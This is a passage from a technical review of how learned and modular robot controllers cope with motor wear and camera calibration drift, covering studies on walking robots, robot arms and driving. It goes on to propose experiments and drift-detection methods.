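Levine and colleagues suggested in 2016 that robots in service could share their experience, which would naturally cover different lighting, objects and wear. Such data would include gradual changes that a short laboratory project misses. It could also create new shortcuts if, for example, a company's oldest arms all work on its oldest product. To prevent this, the company could have new and worn arms perform some of the same tasks, as Xing and colleagues did when they filmed their third object with both cameras.

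## Learned controllers on worn and altered bodies

Walking robots provide the best evidence that a learned policy can tolerate changes in the robot's body. Developers train these policies in simulation, where they can alter the robot's mass or motor strength before every practice run. Some have used a single policy on a real robot for months while its parts wore down. The policies are end-to-end, since one network turns sensor readings into target joint angles, but they do not use cameras. The results therefore apply to changes in friction, weight and motors, not to camera drift.

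### Training on many bodies

Most of these results depend on dynamics randomization. A developer lists the physical quantities that are uncertain or likely to change, such as the mass of each link, and chooses a range for each one. At the start of each practice run, or episode, the simulator draws a value from each range and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy controls the resulting body without receiving these values, and earns a reward at every step for, say, matching a commanded speed. After many episodes on different bodies, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the average reward, then repeats the process.

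Let μ be the list of values drawn for one episode and rₜ the reward at step t. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J = E_μ[ E( Σ γᵗ rₜ | μ ) ]

The inner average covers the runs on one body, and the outer average covers all the bodies in the ranges. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. Because of the outer average, a policy scores badly if it walks perfectly on a new robot but falls over on a worn one. As long as wear stays within the ranges, the worn robot is still one of the bodies that the policy trained to control.

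In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) used wide training ranges for Cassie, a two-legged robot that is 1.1 metres tall, weighs 31 kg and has ten motors. The table compares these ranges with the changes they later tested in simulation.

| Quantity | Range in training | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each link | 50% to 150% of normal | 30% heavier |
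| Gains of the motor controllers | 70% to 130% of normal | 40% higher |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 4.0 N·m·s/rad | 8 times the default |
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Centre of mass | ±10 cm for the pelvis, ±5 cm for other links | 8 cm on all links |
| Communication delay | 0 to 25 ms | 25 ms |
| Spring stiffness | 80% to 120% of normal | Not tested |
| Constant offset in joint readings | ±0.11° | Not tested |

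They varied the motor gains partly to imitate ageing motors. The last row is a small version of the joint drift that causes problems in robot arms.

### Inferring a change without naming it

A policy that reacts only to the current sensor readings has to respond to them the same way for every body in the range. It can do better if it also receives its recent commands and how the joints responded.

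Cassie's policy outputs target angles 33 times a second, and a simple controller at each joint converts them into motor torque 2,000 times a second. The controller acts much like a spring, applying more torque as the gap between the target and actual angles grows. A joint that carries a load therefore hangs slightly below its target, and the size of the gap contains information about the load and the motor.

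Suppose a joint holds out a link of length l with a mass m at its end, roughly horizontally. Let u be the commanded angle, q the actual angle, k the motor's torque per radian of gap, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Leaving out damping, the joint moves according to

ml²q̈ = k(u − q) − mgl

Dividing by m gives

l²q̈ = (k/m)(u − q) − gl

The motor's strength and the load's mass now appear only as the ratio k/m. This ratio falls to 0.8 of its old value whether the motor loses 20 percent of its strength or the load becomes 25 percent heavier, so the same commands produce exactly the same motion in both cases.

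For example, let k be 100 newton-metres per radian and let the load exert 10 newton-metres. At rest, the joint hangs 0.1 radians below its target, or about 6 degrees. After either change it hangs 0.125 radians below, and the policy can restore the old position by raising its target by 0.025 radians. To find this correction, it needs its recent commands and the joint's readings, but it doesn't need to determine whether the motor got weaker or the load got heavier. (A whole robot offers more clues than one joint, since a heavier body loads both legs and a weak knee affects only one.)

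A single reading isn't enough while the robot is walking, because a footstep or a push also moves joints away from their targets. Li, Peng and colleagues therefore gave the network two records. One covers the last four time steps, about a tenth of a second. The other covers two seconds and contains 66 pairs of commands and readings, which a small convolutional network called the history encoder compresses into a short list of numbers. The weights stay fixed after training, and only these numbers change as the robot's body changes. Slow drift is an easy case for this kind of adaptation because the body barely changes over two seconds.

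Li, Peng and colleagues trained seven other designs with the same method to find out whether the records help. Removing past commands while keeping past readings lowered the reward in training, as the example would suggest. They then told the policies to walk in place for ten seconds. In simulation, nearly all the designs did about equally well. On the real robot, the policy with both records stayed almost where it was, while the designs with only the short record, only the long one, or no past commands drifted noticeably to the left. They repeated the test with three separately trained copies of each design and got consistent results.

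One of the other designs learned to estimate a summary of the simulator's physical parameters and passed the estimate to its controller. With this design, the real robot walked forward quickly when told to stay in place. Li, Peng and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable errors in such estimates. An explicit estimate of the robot's condition therefore doesn't always help, although the summary here was eight learned numbers that a technician couldn't have interpreted or corrected.

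The policy can't detect a false zero in a joint's encoder by comparing commands with responses, because the false reading still matches the command. It could detect the error only through another sensor, such as the one that measures the robot's tilt.

### Altered bodies in simulation

Li, Peng and colleagues made the changes in the table one at a time while simulated Cassies ran, jumped and walked. The changes to the body clearly altered the history encoder's output but barely changed the robot's tracking errors. The 40 percent increase in motor gains was outside the training range, as was the 8 cm shift in the centre of mass for every link except the pelvis. The policies could therefore extrapolate somewhat beyond the bodies they trained on.

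Doubling the largest sensor noise used in training also had little effect. But this noise averaged zero, so the encoder could filter it out. A drifting joint offset always has the same sign, and the test doesn't show how a larger one would affect the robot.

Some of the tolerance came from training on many tasks. When the researchers moved the centre of mass of every link 8 cm backwards, a policy trained only to walk forward at 0.6 metres per second fell over, even though its training had included varied bodies. A policy trained to walk in all directions stayed upright by using its backward gait, which made it follow the forward command less closely.

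### Months of use on real robots

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is an early report of a learned controller that kept working despite wear. The researchers trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on 30 simulated versions of its body, with link masses varied by up to 15 percent and centres of mass and joint positions by up to 2 cm.

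Hwangbo and colleagues then used the policies on the real robot for more than three months without modifying them. The robot was used heavily with many controllers, a change in configuration added about 2 kg, and a new drive had a spring three times stiffer than the original. They report that all their policies performed robustly throughout.

This is a short statement from the people who built the system, who did not test the changes in a controlled trial. They give no measurements from before and after the changes, no count of falls, and no results for another controller over the same period. The stiffer spring is the most interesting change, because spring stiffness isn't among the properties they list as varying between the 30 bodies. But a stiffer spring may also make a joint easier to control, since the joint follows its motor with less lag.

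In the Cassie study, Li, Peng and colleagues tested one walking policy on three dates without tuning it in between, varying the speed and height commands in each test. The table gives the average absolute error between the commands and what the robot did.

| Date of test | Days since the first test | Forward speed | Sideways speed | Walking height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | 0 | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 6 cm |
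| 30 June 2023 | 325 | 0.10 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 6 cm |
| 14 December 2023 | 492 | 0.11 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 5 cm |

The errors hardly changed in sixteen months. The commands differed between tests, which could easily explain differences of one or two hundredths of a metre per second. This consistency is impressive for a robot that can fall over, and the measured errors are much better evidence than a general statement that the policy still works.

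It is harder to say how much wear the policy overcame. Li, Peng and colleagues say the robot's dynamics had changed significantly and suggest that repeated impacts could alter joint friction, but they give no measurements of friction or motor strength for the three dates. The speeds are also the robot's own estimates, which depend partly on its joint readings. If those readings drifted, the speed errors in the table could be too small. An external motion-capture system would have avoided this problem.

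They contrast their result with controllers whose gains engineers tune on the hardware. They say these controllers, which include most model-based ones, often need manual updates as the robot wears. Their comparison with the controller supplied by Cassie's manufacturer gives this some support. Without manual tuning of its gains, that controller let the robot drift sideways when told to stay in place. This shows that the controller needed tuning, but not how often it would need retuning. The claim could be tested by tuning a model-based controller on the first date and running it alongside the learned policy on all three.

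A model-based controller can also adjust its gains as it runs. Li, Peng and colleagues explain that engineers have long used adaptive control, in which software either estimates a system's physical parameters and adjusts the control law to match, or adjusts the control law directly from recent commands and responses. They place their own policy in the second category. If it keeps working longer than a controller with fixed gains, some of that advantage therefore comes from adaptation, which modular systems can also use.

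### Two damaged motors

The same Berkeley group got a more direct comparison by accident. During the experiments for Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots*, a malfunction partly damaged two motors in Cassie's right leg, including the knee motor, leaving them unable to produce as much torque as the matching motors in the left leg.

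Two model-based controllers, one of them the factory default, could no longer make the damaged robot walk reliably. The non-default controller could lower the robot's body but couldn't raise it back to normal height because the right leg was too weak. The learned policy made the damaged robot walk on the first try, with no extra tuning.

Li, Cheng and colleagues credit dynamics randomization, especially of the damping in each joint. They varied damping only between 75 and 115 percent of normal and did not list motor strength among the varied quantities. Their explanation is plausible because extra damping absorbs torque, so a heavily damped joint responds somewhat like one with a weak motor, and training on one can help with the other. But this was a single incident on one robot, and they report no measurements of the motors' torque loss or of how well the robot walked afterwards.

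### Estimating the health of each joint

More recent work trains policies specifically for weakened joints. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, describe each joint's condition by a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is healthy and 0 is disabled. In simulation, they multiply the policy's command for a joint by this number before the robot carries it out:

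executed command = health × intended command

A network called HealthNet estimates each joint's health from the last ten steps of commands and readings. It trains on the true values from the simulator. After training, the policy receives only the estimates and can shift work from weak joints to stronger ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared this system with two baseline policies, one trained only on healthy robots and the other trained on the same weakened robots as their system but without a health estimate. The table shows results for two walking robots, Cassie and the four-legged Go2, and for a Panda arm. Scores are average total reward per episode for the walking robots and success rate for the arm.

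| Simulated task | Trained on healthy robots | Trained on weakened robots | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda, opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Panda, picking up an object | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

Training on weakened bodies alone helped only modestly and slightly lowered success at stacking cubes. This seems to conflict with the success of dynamics randomization on the real Cassie. The results probably differ because the second baseline's policy received only the current observation, whereas the real Cassie's policy also received two seconds of history. HealthNet's gain could therefore come partly from using history rather than from identifying each joint's condition.

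A further test helps to separate these explanations. When HealthNet summarised the whole robot's health in one number instead of giving one per joint, performance fell to 82.3 percent of the full system's, so information about individual joints was useful. It is still untested whether explicit health numbers would do better than an unlabelled history encoder like Cassie's.

Zhang and colleagues set the health of the weakened joints in these tests to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, and often weakened several joints at once. For the Panda, they tested every combination of one to four of its seven joints, with the same health value for each weakened joint. Only 7 of the resulting 392 conditions have a single joint at 0.7, the mildest case. The averages therefore mostly describe severe damage, and a 5 percent loss of effectiveness in one gearbox is milder than anything in the test.

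Zhang and colleagues don't set a health value at which a robot counts as failed, so the results don't show how weak a joint can become before the robot falls or drops an object. The health estimates helped in most conditions but not all. The system that used them beat the policy trained on healthy robots in 84.2 percent of the Cassie conditions and 81.8 percent of the Panda conditions.

For the walking robots, a policy's command is an offset from a default pose, and the group simulates damage with a health value that shrinks this offset. A joint with a health of 0 therefore stays at its default angle, and its controller can still hold it there at full strength, whereas a real joint with a failed motor would go limp. The group plans to test on hardware and to study response delays and damage that changes over time.

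### What randomization leaves out

Dynamics randomization can prepare a policy only for changes that the simulator can represent. Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* with BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid whose motors drive its legs through linkages. To simulate the backlash, or play, in the linkages, they let a linkage move almost freely within a small gap and stiffen beyond it.

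Policies trained without simulated backlash were brittle on the real BRUCE robot and tended to fail when it tipped backwards. Its heels are short, and the backlash limited how hard they could press on the ground. Policies trained with simulated backlash lifted a foot and stepped earlier to recover. Tanaka and colleagues describe this difference qualitatively and give no fall counts.

The play, or backlash, in BRUCE's legs is part of the design, so this isn't a test of wear. The randomized quantities include mass, motor stiffness, terrain and a tilt of up to 3.4 degrees in the body's motion sensor, but not the amount of backlash. Because backlash grows as gears wear, a developer who wanted a policy to last for years would need to vary it too.

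ANYmal's policies were also sensitive to how the simulator represented the motors. In the simulator, Hwangbo and colleagues predicted each motor's torque with a small network trained on less than four minutes of data from the real robot. When they trained walking policies with an idealised motor model instead, the robot couldn't take a single step without falling. The same happened with a detailed hand-built model they had tuned for more than a week. They suspect these models misrepresented delays in the motors and software. The policies that coped with 2 kg of extra weight might therefore have failed if wear had changed the timing of the motors.

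Developers can't solve this by making every range very wide. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that a policy trained on the full ranges from the start tended to stand still, since standing was safer than walking on an unpredictable body. They avoided this by widening the ranges gradually over the first 2,000 rounds of training. In the later Cassie study, Li, Peng and colleagues also taught the robot to move before they varied the physics, but they still warn that overly wide ranges can stop a robot from learning anything useful. When they added random pushes to the training for jumping, the robot didn't learn to jump.

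### When compensation hides a failing part

A policy that compensates for wear can also keep people from noticing it. Suppose the motor in the single-joint example slowly loses strength while the policy holds the link at the same angle. The gap between the commanded and actual angles grows from 0.1 radians at full strength to 0.2 at half strength and 0.4 at a quarter. The link would look the same until the motor could no longer supply the 10 newton-metres needed to hold it up, and then it would drop.

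The damaged Cassie shows how this could happen. It stopped walking reliably under the model-based controllers, which would have led any operator to inspect the right leg. An operator who had only used the learned policy, which tolerated the damage better, might have kept walking the robot without noticing that two motors were damaged. The steady tracking errors over 492 days are similarly ambiguous, because they would look much the same whether the motors were nearly new or close to failure.

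Conventional controllers can hide wear too. Many include an integral term, which keeps raising the command until the remaining error disappears. This would hold the link in place as well as the learned policy does. With either controller, wear changes the commands even when it doesn't change the motion, so a fault monitor could track the commands. But in the example, a larger gap could also mean a heavier load, so the monitor would need another measurement, such as the motor's current, to identify the cause.

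Compensation may also spread wear. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained shifts effort from weak joints to healthy ones. This is sensible if the robot has to finish its task or get home, but over months the extra load could wear down the healthy joints' gearboxes too.

### From walking to camera-guided manipulation

These results suggest that learned policies can tolerate heavier loads, weaker motors and changed friction. They are much weaker evidence about a VLA on a robot arm, partly because walking requires less precision. Cassie's average height error was 6 cm on the first day, which Li, Peng and colleagues reasonably counted as good tracking. A gripper with that error would miss most small objects. An error of 0.1 degrees in a leg joint's zero position shifts the foot by a millimetre or two, which makes little difference to walking, but a shift of that size could stop an arm from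 inserting a pin.

Unlike Cassie's policy, a standard VLA also receives no history of commands from which it could infer that a motor has weakened and adapt. This matters less on many arms than on a walking robot, because the position controller beneath the VLA already corrects for most changes in friction and load. That controller can't correct an error in a joint's zero position, so the VLA has to compensate by using the camera image to guide the arm.

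Developers would also have trouble copying the training method, because most VLAs learn from recorded demonstrations. A simulator that varied the physics for a VLA would need realistic images and contact between fingers and objects, as well as a realistic arm.

The Panda tests by Zhang and colleagues are the closest of these experiments to manipulation with worn joints. Their policies took joint states, task information and previous commands as input, and the paper mentions no camera images. Zhang and colleagues also don't report success rates for a healthy arm, so it's unclear how much of the failure at stacking cubes came from the weakened joints. Among the tests of camera-guided policies, LIBERO-Plus changes the arm's starting pose but leaves its encoders accurate, and the test with a misreported base position disturbed the robot's coordinates without altering its joints.

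Nobody seems to have published a test of a VLA with false joint zeros or weakened motors, although the joint-zero test would be simple to run. On an arm that lets users edit its stored joint zeros, an experimenter could change one of them by 0.1, 0.5 and then 1 degree and count successes at each setting. This would closely reproduce real encoder drift, because the measured angle would look correct while the actual angle was off. Running the test with the wrist camera covered and then uncovered would show how much of the offset the policy corrects by sight.

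## Direct comparisons of modular and end-to-end systems

The evidence about drift is indirect. Several groups have run a modular system and an end-to-end policy on the same task, but most compared overall success or changed something other than calibration, such as the building or the obstacles. A few driving studies disturbed camera calibration but did not compare two complete driving systems.

### Finding objects in six homes

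In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) compared the three designs described in the Robohub article, using a small wheeled robot called Stretch in six homes that were new to it. Each design made 60 attempts to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At each step the robot took a new image, then moved forward 25 cm, turned 30 degrees or stopped. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the object in at most 200 steps, with no more than 20 collisions.

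| Design | Simulated homes | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with learned exploration | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | Not used in all six |
| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

The study's headline result for end-to-end learning compares two different networks, one that succeeded 77 percent of the time in simulation and another that succeeded 23 percent of the time in the real world. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and tried each ten times in one real home. The version that scored 77 percent in simulation failed all ten times. They chose the version that succeeded three times, which had scored 48 percent in simulation. Its success rate therefore fell by about 25 percentage points between simulation and the real world, not 54.

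The modular system transferred better because its exploration network received only the map of labelled objects, not the camera images. The software drew this map from depth readings as a floor plan with 5 cm cells, on which a couch looks much the same in real and simulated homes. The end-to-end network also received object labels, but it processed the colour images directly too, and had learned to do so from simulated images.

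The simulated images differed greatly from real ones. When Gervet and colleagues took an object-labelling network trained on simulated images and tested it in real homes, its accuracy score fell from 0.45 to 0.10. In the modular system, they could avoid this problem by substituting a network trained on photographs. Making the same substitution in the end-to-end system meant retraining the policy.

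The modular system failed six times. Noisy depth readings caused three of the failures, for instance by closing off a doorway on the map. Reflections in television screens caused two more, and in the remaining one the robot ran out of steps while exploring. The end-to-end policy failed 46 times, and in 18 of those attempts the robot had more than 20 collisions. The policy also tended to revisit the same places or to detect the object without stopping beside it.

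All three designs used the same camera and received a new image at every step, so differences in feedback don't explain the gap. The training data did differ, since only the end-to-end policy had to use simulated colour images to learn how to move.

This gap between simulation and reality is only a proxy for slow drift. It changes the texture and light of the whole image, whereas a sagging camera bracket slightly shifts a familiar image. The floor plan protects against changes in appearance, but the software still needs the camera's pose to draw it. Gervet and colleagues call the modular methods independent of camera parameters, which is true as long as someone enters the new values when the camera changes. If the camera tilts by one degree and nobody updates the stored value, the floor four metres away appears about 70 mm too high or too low. This error is larger than one map cell, and the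 software could mistake the floor for an obstacle.

The result is also from 2022, when the end-to-end policy's method led a simulation benchmark. That policy learned from 80,000 human demonstrations recorded in a simulator, whereas many newer policies, including most of the VLAs in the camera experiments, learned from images of real robots. The 23 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a current policy would do.

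### Learning to drive or learning to tune

*Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compared modular and end-to-end obstacle avoidance under better matched training conditions, using a small ground robot with a laser scanner. The modular system used a classical planner called DWA, which samples possible speed commands, scores them and picks the best. A learned network adjusted the planner's parameters once a second, including its speed limits and the safety margin around obstacles. In the end-to-end system, a network set the robot's forward and turning speeds directly, five times a second.

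Both systems learned by trial and error in the same simulated obstacle fields, each five metres square, using the same learning algorithm and network design. Xu and colleagues trained them on 10, 50 or 250 fields and tested them on 50 others, with 20 attempts in each. They measured success, travel time, how often the robot came within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, and how smoothly it drove.

After training on 10 fields, the end-to-end policy performed best on those fields, finishing about 25 seconds faster than the planner with default settings. On new fields it failed badly, while the planner with learned settings did only slightly worse than on its training fields. After training on 250 fields, both learned systems were about 10 seconds faster than the default planner on new fields, but the end-to-end policy still had the lowest success rate and came too close to obstacles much more often.

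Xu and colleagues then built three real courses and ran each system three times on each course. The table gives the average time of the successful runs and the number of successes.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, default settings | 26.5 s (3/3) | 29.8 s (3/3) | 53.7 s (3/3) |
| Planner, settings learned from laser scans | 12.4 s (3/3) | 24.2 s (3/3) | 23.4 s (3/3) |
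| Planner, settings learned from an obstacle map | 11.7 s (3/3) | 14.7 s (3/3) | 19.0 s (3/3) |
| End-to-end, from laser scans | 11.3 s (3/3) | 15.2 s (1/3) | None (0/3) |

Each course had only three runs, but the results agree with the simulation. The end-to-end policy did worse even though it chose new commands more often than the other network chose new settings, so a lack of feedback is unlikely to be the reason. The modular system probably benefited from its planner, which checks every command for collisions without having to learn how.

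Nobody moved the laser scanner in this study, but the safety margin matters for drift. An engineer who expects the scanner to twist by up to one degree can add 5 cm to the margin around every obstacle, which covers the resulting error out to nearly three metres, but the robot will then avoid some narrow gaps that it could have passed through. The end-to-end policy keeps whatever distance its training rewarded, and an engineer would normally have to retrain it to widen that distance. An engineer can therefore use an explicit parameter to allow for unmeasured drift, as well as to enter a correction.

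### Robot arms with pretrained parts

Engineers can now build a modular arm controller from pretrained networks without collecting any robot data. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared one such pipeline, *TiPToP*, with π0.5-DROID. The latter is a version of π0.5 trained further on 350 hours of demonstrations from DROID, a standard set-up with a Franka arm. TiPToP estimates the depth at every pixel of a stereo image from a camera on the arm's wrist. One pretrained network then proposes grasps, others identify and outline the objects, and a planner computes the whole motion.

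Over 28 scenes with 165 attempts per system, TiPToP succeeded 98 times and π0.5-DROID 55 times. Its lead varied with who ran the trials.

| Trials | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, outside team | 42 of 75 | 27 of 75 |
| Real arm, TiPToP's developers | 28 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Simulation | 28 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

The outside team found a 20-point lead, while the developers found a 48-point lead. The two teams used different scenes, so the gap between their results may not be due to bias, but the outside team's figure is safer to rely on.

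TiPToP's advantage also came from tasks that have little to do with calibration. It clearly outperformed π0.5-DROID when the robot had to ignore distracting objects, identify the largest toy or carry out several steps in order. On simple tasks, such as putting a marker on a tray, π0.5-DROID succeeded in 27 of 40 trials and TiPToP in 22. Camera drift mainly affects whether the gripper reaches the right place, and these simple tasks come closest to testing that alone. The pipeline had no advantage on them, even with a fresh calibration.

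π0.5-DROID ran at 15 Hz with images from a wrist camera and an external camera, whereas TiPToP observed the scene once and then moved without further visual feedback. This mismatch between closed-loop and open-loop control can be mistaken for a difference in architecture. It affected the results because only π0.5-DROID could try again after a grasp slipped.

TiPToP relies on a stored transform for its wrist camera. If the camera has tilted by one degree since calibration, the pipeline's position estimate for an object half a metre away will be off by 8.7 mm. Shen and colleagues had to write their own motion controller to keep the gripper within 5 mm of its planned path, and they warn that errors below a centimetre can make a grasp or placement fail. The error from one degree of tilt would exceed that 5 mm limit, though a gripper that opens to 85 mm would still close around many household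 objects.

The group suggests closing the loop by running perception and planning again after each pick-and-place step. This would help after a random slip, but it wouldn't correct a tilted camera if the arm returned to the same viewpoint, since the stored transform would still be wrong. A second look from closer in would help more, because the one-degree error shrinks to 2.6 mm at 150 mm from the object.

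Shen and colleagues also traced each failure in 173 separate trials to a part of the pipeline, which would be hard to do with π0.5-DROID. Of the 55 failures, 31 came from missed or unstable grasps, 13 from wrong object shapes, 6 from misidentified objects and 5 from the planner. The list doesn't include calibration, but a bad camera transform would probably show up as missed grasps. Someone who knows only that grasping failed might replace the grasp network when the problem is a loose camera bracket.

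*TiPToP* also reports results from MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark, but they don't test how TiPToP handles drift. In a variant called RandCam, TiPToP scored 47.8 percent, close to its 50.0 and 48.5 percent on two related variants. WALL-OSS-0.5, a VLA, scored 30.1 percent on RandCam and about 47 percent on the other two. TiPToP used only the wrist camera, and the simulator gave it the true depth and camera pose, so its stored calibration was never wrong.

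The external camera's position can strongly affect how well the VLA does in such comparisons, and could determine whether it beats a pipeline. *MolmoB0T* (2026) notes that most DROID demonstrations were filmed from over the robot's left or right shoulder. In real-world tests, π0.5-DROID improved greatly when the researchers varied the external camera's position less, while policies trained on much more varied simulated data changed little.

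Another comparison, *WorkBenchMark* (2026), tests a planning pipeline and a VLA, π0.5, on simulated LEGO assembly. The planner works out how to build a structure by taking it apart. The researchers used it to generate demonstrations of the test tasks, fine-tuned π0.5 on them and tested it with the same simulator and camera set-up. Its success rate averaged 42.5 percent, compared with 38.25 percent without fine-tuning and apparently 77.5 percent for the planning pipeline. On the hardest structures, the fine-tuned policy succeeded only 2 percent of the time. Giving the VLA the planner's assembly plan did not clearly improve its results, which suggests that it struggled with precise placement rather than with the order of the steps. This policy would be a poor subject for a drift test because it often fails even without drift.

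*From Grounding to Manipulation* (2025) warns that perception errors in modular pipelines pass to later stages without mitigation. TiPToP has no later step that would catch such errors.

### Disturbing the camera or the number

Driving researchers have studied wrong camera extrinsics more directly. *MapLightning* (2026) presents a network that maps lane markings and road edges from a car's cameras without using the extrinsics. Its developers compared it with Dense BEV Projection, which uses them to project the images onto the ground. They added random errors to every camera's stored extrinsics and scored the maps from 0 to 100. On one dataset, Dense BEV Projection's score fell from 26.7 to 12.8 at the largest rotation errors and to 7.5 at the largest position errors, while MapLightning's stayed at 35.3.

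The second result was certain in advance, because the researchers changed only the stored calibration numbers and left the images alone, which couldn't affect a network that doesn't use those numbers. If a real camera had sagged, the images would have changed, and MapLightning might have done worse. A camera's calibration can be disturbed in three ways, which affect the two designs differently.

| What the researcher changes | System that uses stored extrinsics | System that ignores them |
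|---|---|---|
| The stored value only | Wrong geometry | No effect |
| The camera, with the stored value updated | Unfamiliar view | Unfamiliar view |
| The camera, with the stored value left alone | Wrong geometry and unfamiliar view | Unfamiliar view |

Only the test in the last row reproduces drift. Changing the stored value favours end-to-end policies, while moving the camera and supplying its new pose favours pipelines. Even under drift, the pipeline doesn't necessarily lose more performance. Its learned parts may work well from an unfamiliar view because they only have to recognise objects, whereas an end-to-end policy also has to determine the robot's movements.

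Geometric errors of realistic size may only slightly reduce a perception system's accuracy. *MambaFusion* (2026) presents an object detector for cars that combines cameras with laser scanners. It cites half a degree as a realistic drift in the field, which matches the median in the camera caps. With rotation errors of that size in its stored camera poses, the detector kept 96.7 percent of its original score, or 98.1 percent with an added module that aligns the two sensors. This test also changed only the stored poses, and it measured detection rather than driving.

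*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) reports results for complete end-to-end driving networks with displaced cameras. The path planned by one network, DiffusionDrive, was off by an average of 0.57 metres with the original cameras, 0.67 metres with a 5-degree pitch change, and 0.96 metres with a 10-degree change in the opposite direction. Its collision rate rose from 0.08 percent with the original cameras to 0.11 and 0.24 percent, respectively, with the two pitch changes.

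The path error is a weak measure of how well a network uses its cameras. AD-MLP, which plans from the car's own motion and receives no images, had an error of only 0.29 metres, about half of DiffusionDrive's lowest error. The comparison also includes no modular pipeline. According to *GraphBEV++* (2026), most studies of end-to-end driving ignore the effect of changes in extrinsic calibration. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a narrative review without experiments of its own, Kapse (2026) notes a lack of comprehensive studies that directly compare modular and end-to-end systems.

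### The missing experiment

A decisive test would run both designs on the same robot, with the same sensors and task, and gradually introduce a known drift, with and without recalibration. No published study appears to have done this. The work with learned and model-based controllers on the ageing walking robots is similar in some ways, but nobody measured how far the robots had drifted or ran both kinds of controller throughout.

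The closest test with cameras covers only VLAs. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 simulated episodes in which the external camera moved continuously from its training position to a new one over the first 120 control steps, swinging by up to 60 degrees. At the 60-degree extreme, it moved half a degree per step, as much as the median camera cap drifted in total. This is more like someone moving the camera than like a camera gradually working loose.

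The study by Lyu and colleagues does include a useful form of recalibration, software called HOMEWARD that redraws each image as the training camera would have seen it and passes the result to an unmodified policy. When they redrew the images using the simulator's true depth and camera poses, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks with displaced cameras rose from 79.7 to 90.4 percent. With estimates from a general-purpose vision network, it fell to 72.8 percent because the redrawn robot arm came out torn and scattered. HOMEWARD solves this by drawing the arm from its joint readings, which raised success to 91.4 percent. By default, it makes no correction when it estimates that the camera has turned less than half a degree and barely shifted, so it would leave much realistic drift uncorrected.

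TiPToP and π0.5-DROID run on the same arm with a wrist camera, so the equipment for a direct comparison already exists. An experimenter could put an adjustable wedge under the camera and increase its tilt by a tenth of a degree per session, up to two degrees, leaving TiPToP's stored transform unchanged. The two systems would alternate attempts on the same objects in the same positions. Every few sessions, the experimenter would return the wedge to zero for a block of attempts, to separate the effect of the tilt from changes in lighting or wear in the arm.

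To separate the effect of architecture from that of feedback, the test would need a second version of each system: a pipeline that takes another image close to the object, and a VLA that carries out long action chunks without a new image. The VLA should also learn the test tasks from demonstrations recorded on this arm just after calibration. The tasks should include one with a loose tolerance, such as dropping a cube into a bowl, and one with a tight tolerance, such as inserting a pin. With half a degree of drift, both systems would probably manage the cube, so that task alone would not distinguish them.

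The recalibration trials should give both systems the same technician time. In one hour, the technician could remeasure the camera's position for the pipeline, or record new demonstrations for the VLA and start fine-tuning it. The experiment should also include operators who don't know when the camera is being tilted and who report when they first suspect a problem. Later rounds could move the external camera, add a false zero to one joint, and then combine the drifts.

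The number of attempts needed is manageable. Suppose both systems succeed on 90 percent of attempts with the camera straight, and at some tilt one falls to 85 percent and the other to 75. The experimenter would need about 390 attempts per system at each camera angle to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one system's success rate fell more than the other's. At a minute per attempt, that is 26 hours of robot time. Recording the gripper's distance from the object's centre at each grasp would make smaller effects detectable.

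A first version of the experiment could run in simulation, where the camera is easy to tilt. The pipeline would have to estimate depth from stereo images and use the camera transform stored before the tilt, as it would on a real arm, rather than receive the true depth and camera pose from the simulator.

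## Noticing and repairing drift

The case for modular pipelines depends on people or software correcting explicit calibration parameters, which requires first noticing that a stored value is wrong. Software can often detect this by comparing the robot's sensors with one another, yet large robot datasets contain many badly wrong camera poses.

### Predicting where the gripper should appear

Suppose an engineer puts a printed marker on the gripper of the arm over the bin. The software works out the marker's position from the joint readings and uses the stored extrinsics to convert it into camera coordinates X, Y and Z, with Z along the viewing axis. The marker should then appear at the horizontal pixel

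u = c + fX/Z

Here c is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. The residual is the distance between this prediction and the marker's actual position in the image. With a focal length of 900 pixels, a half-degree tilt produces a residual of about 8 pixels. If each measurement has a random error of about 2 pixels, one image is enough to detect the tilt. The software needs about 40 images for an 80 percent chance of detecting a tilt of a twentieth of a degree.

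Slow drift produces small residuals that persist, so it helps to add them up. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a framework for comparing anomaly detectors, include a standard way to do this called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

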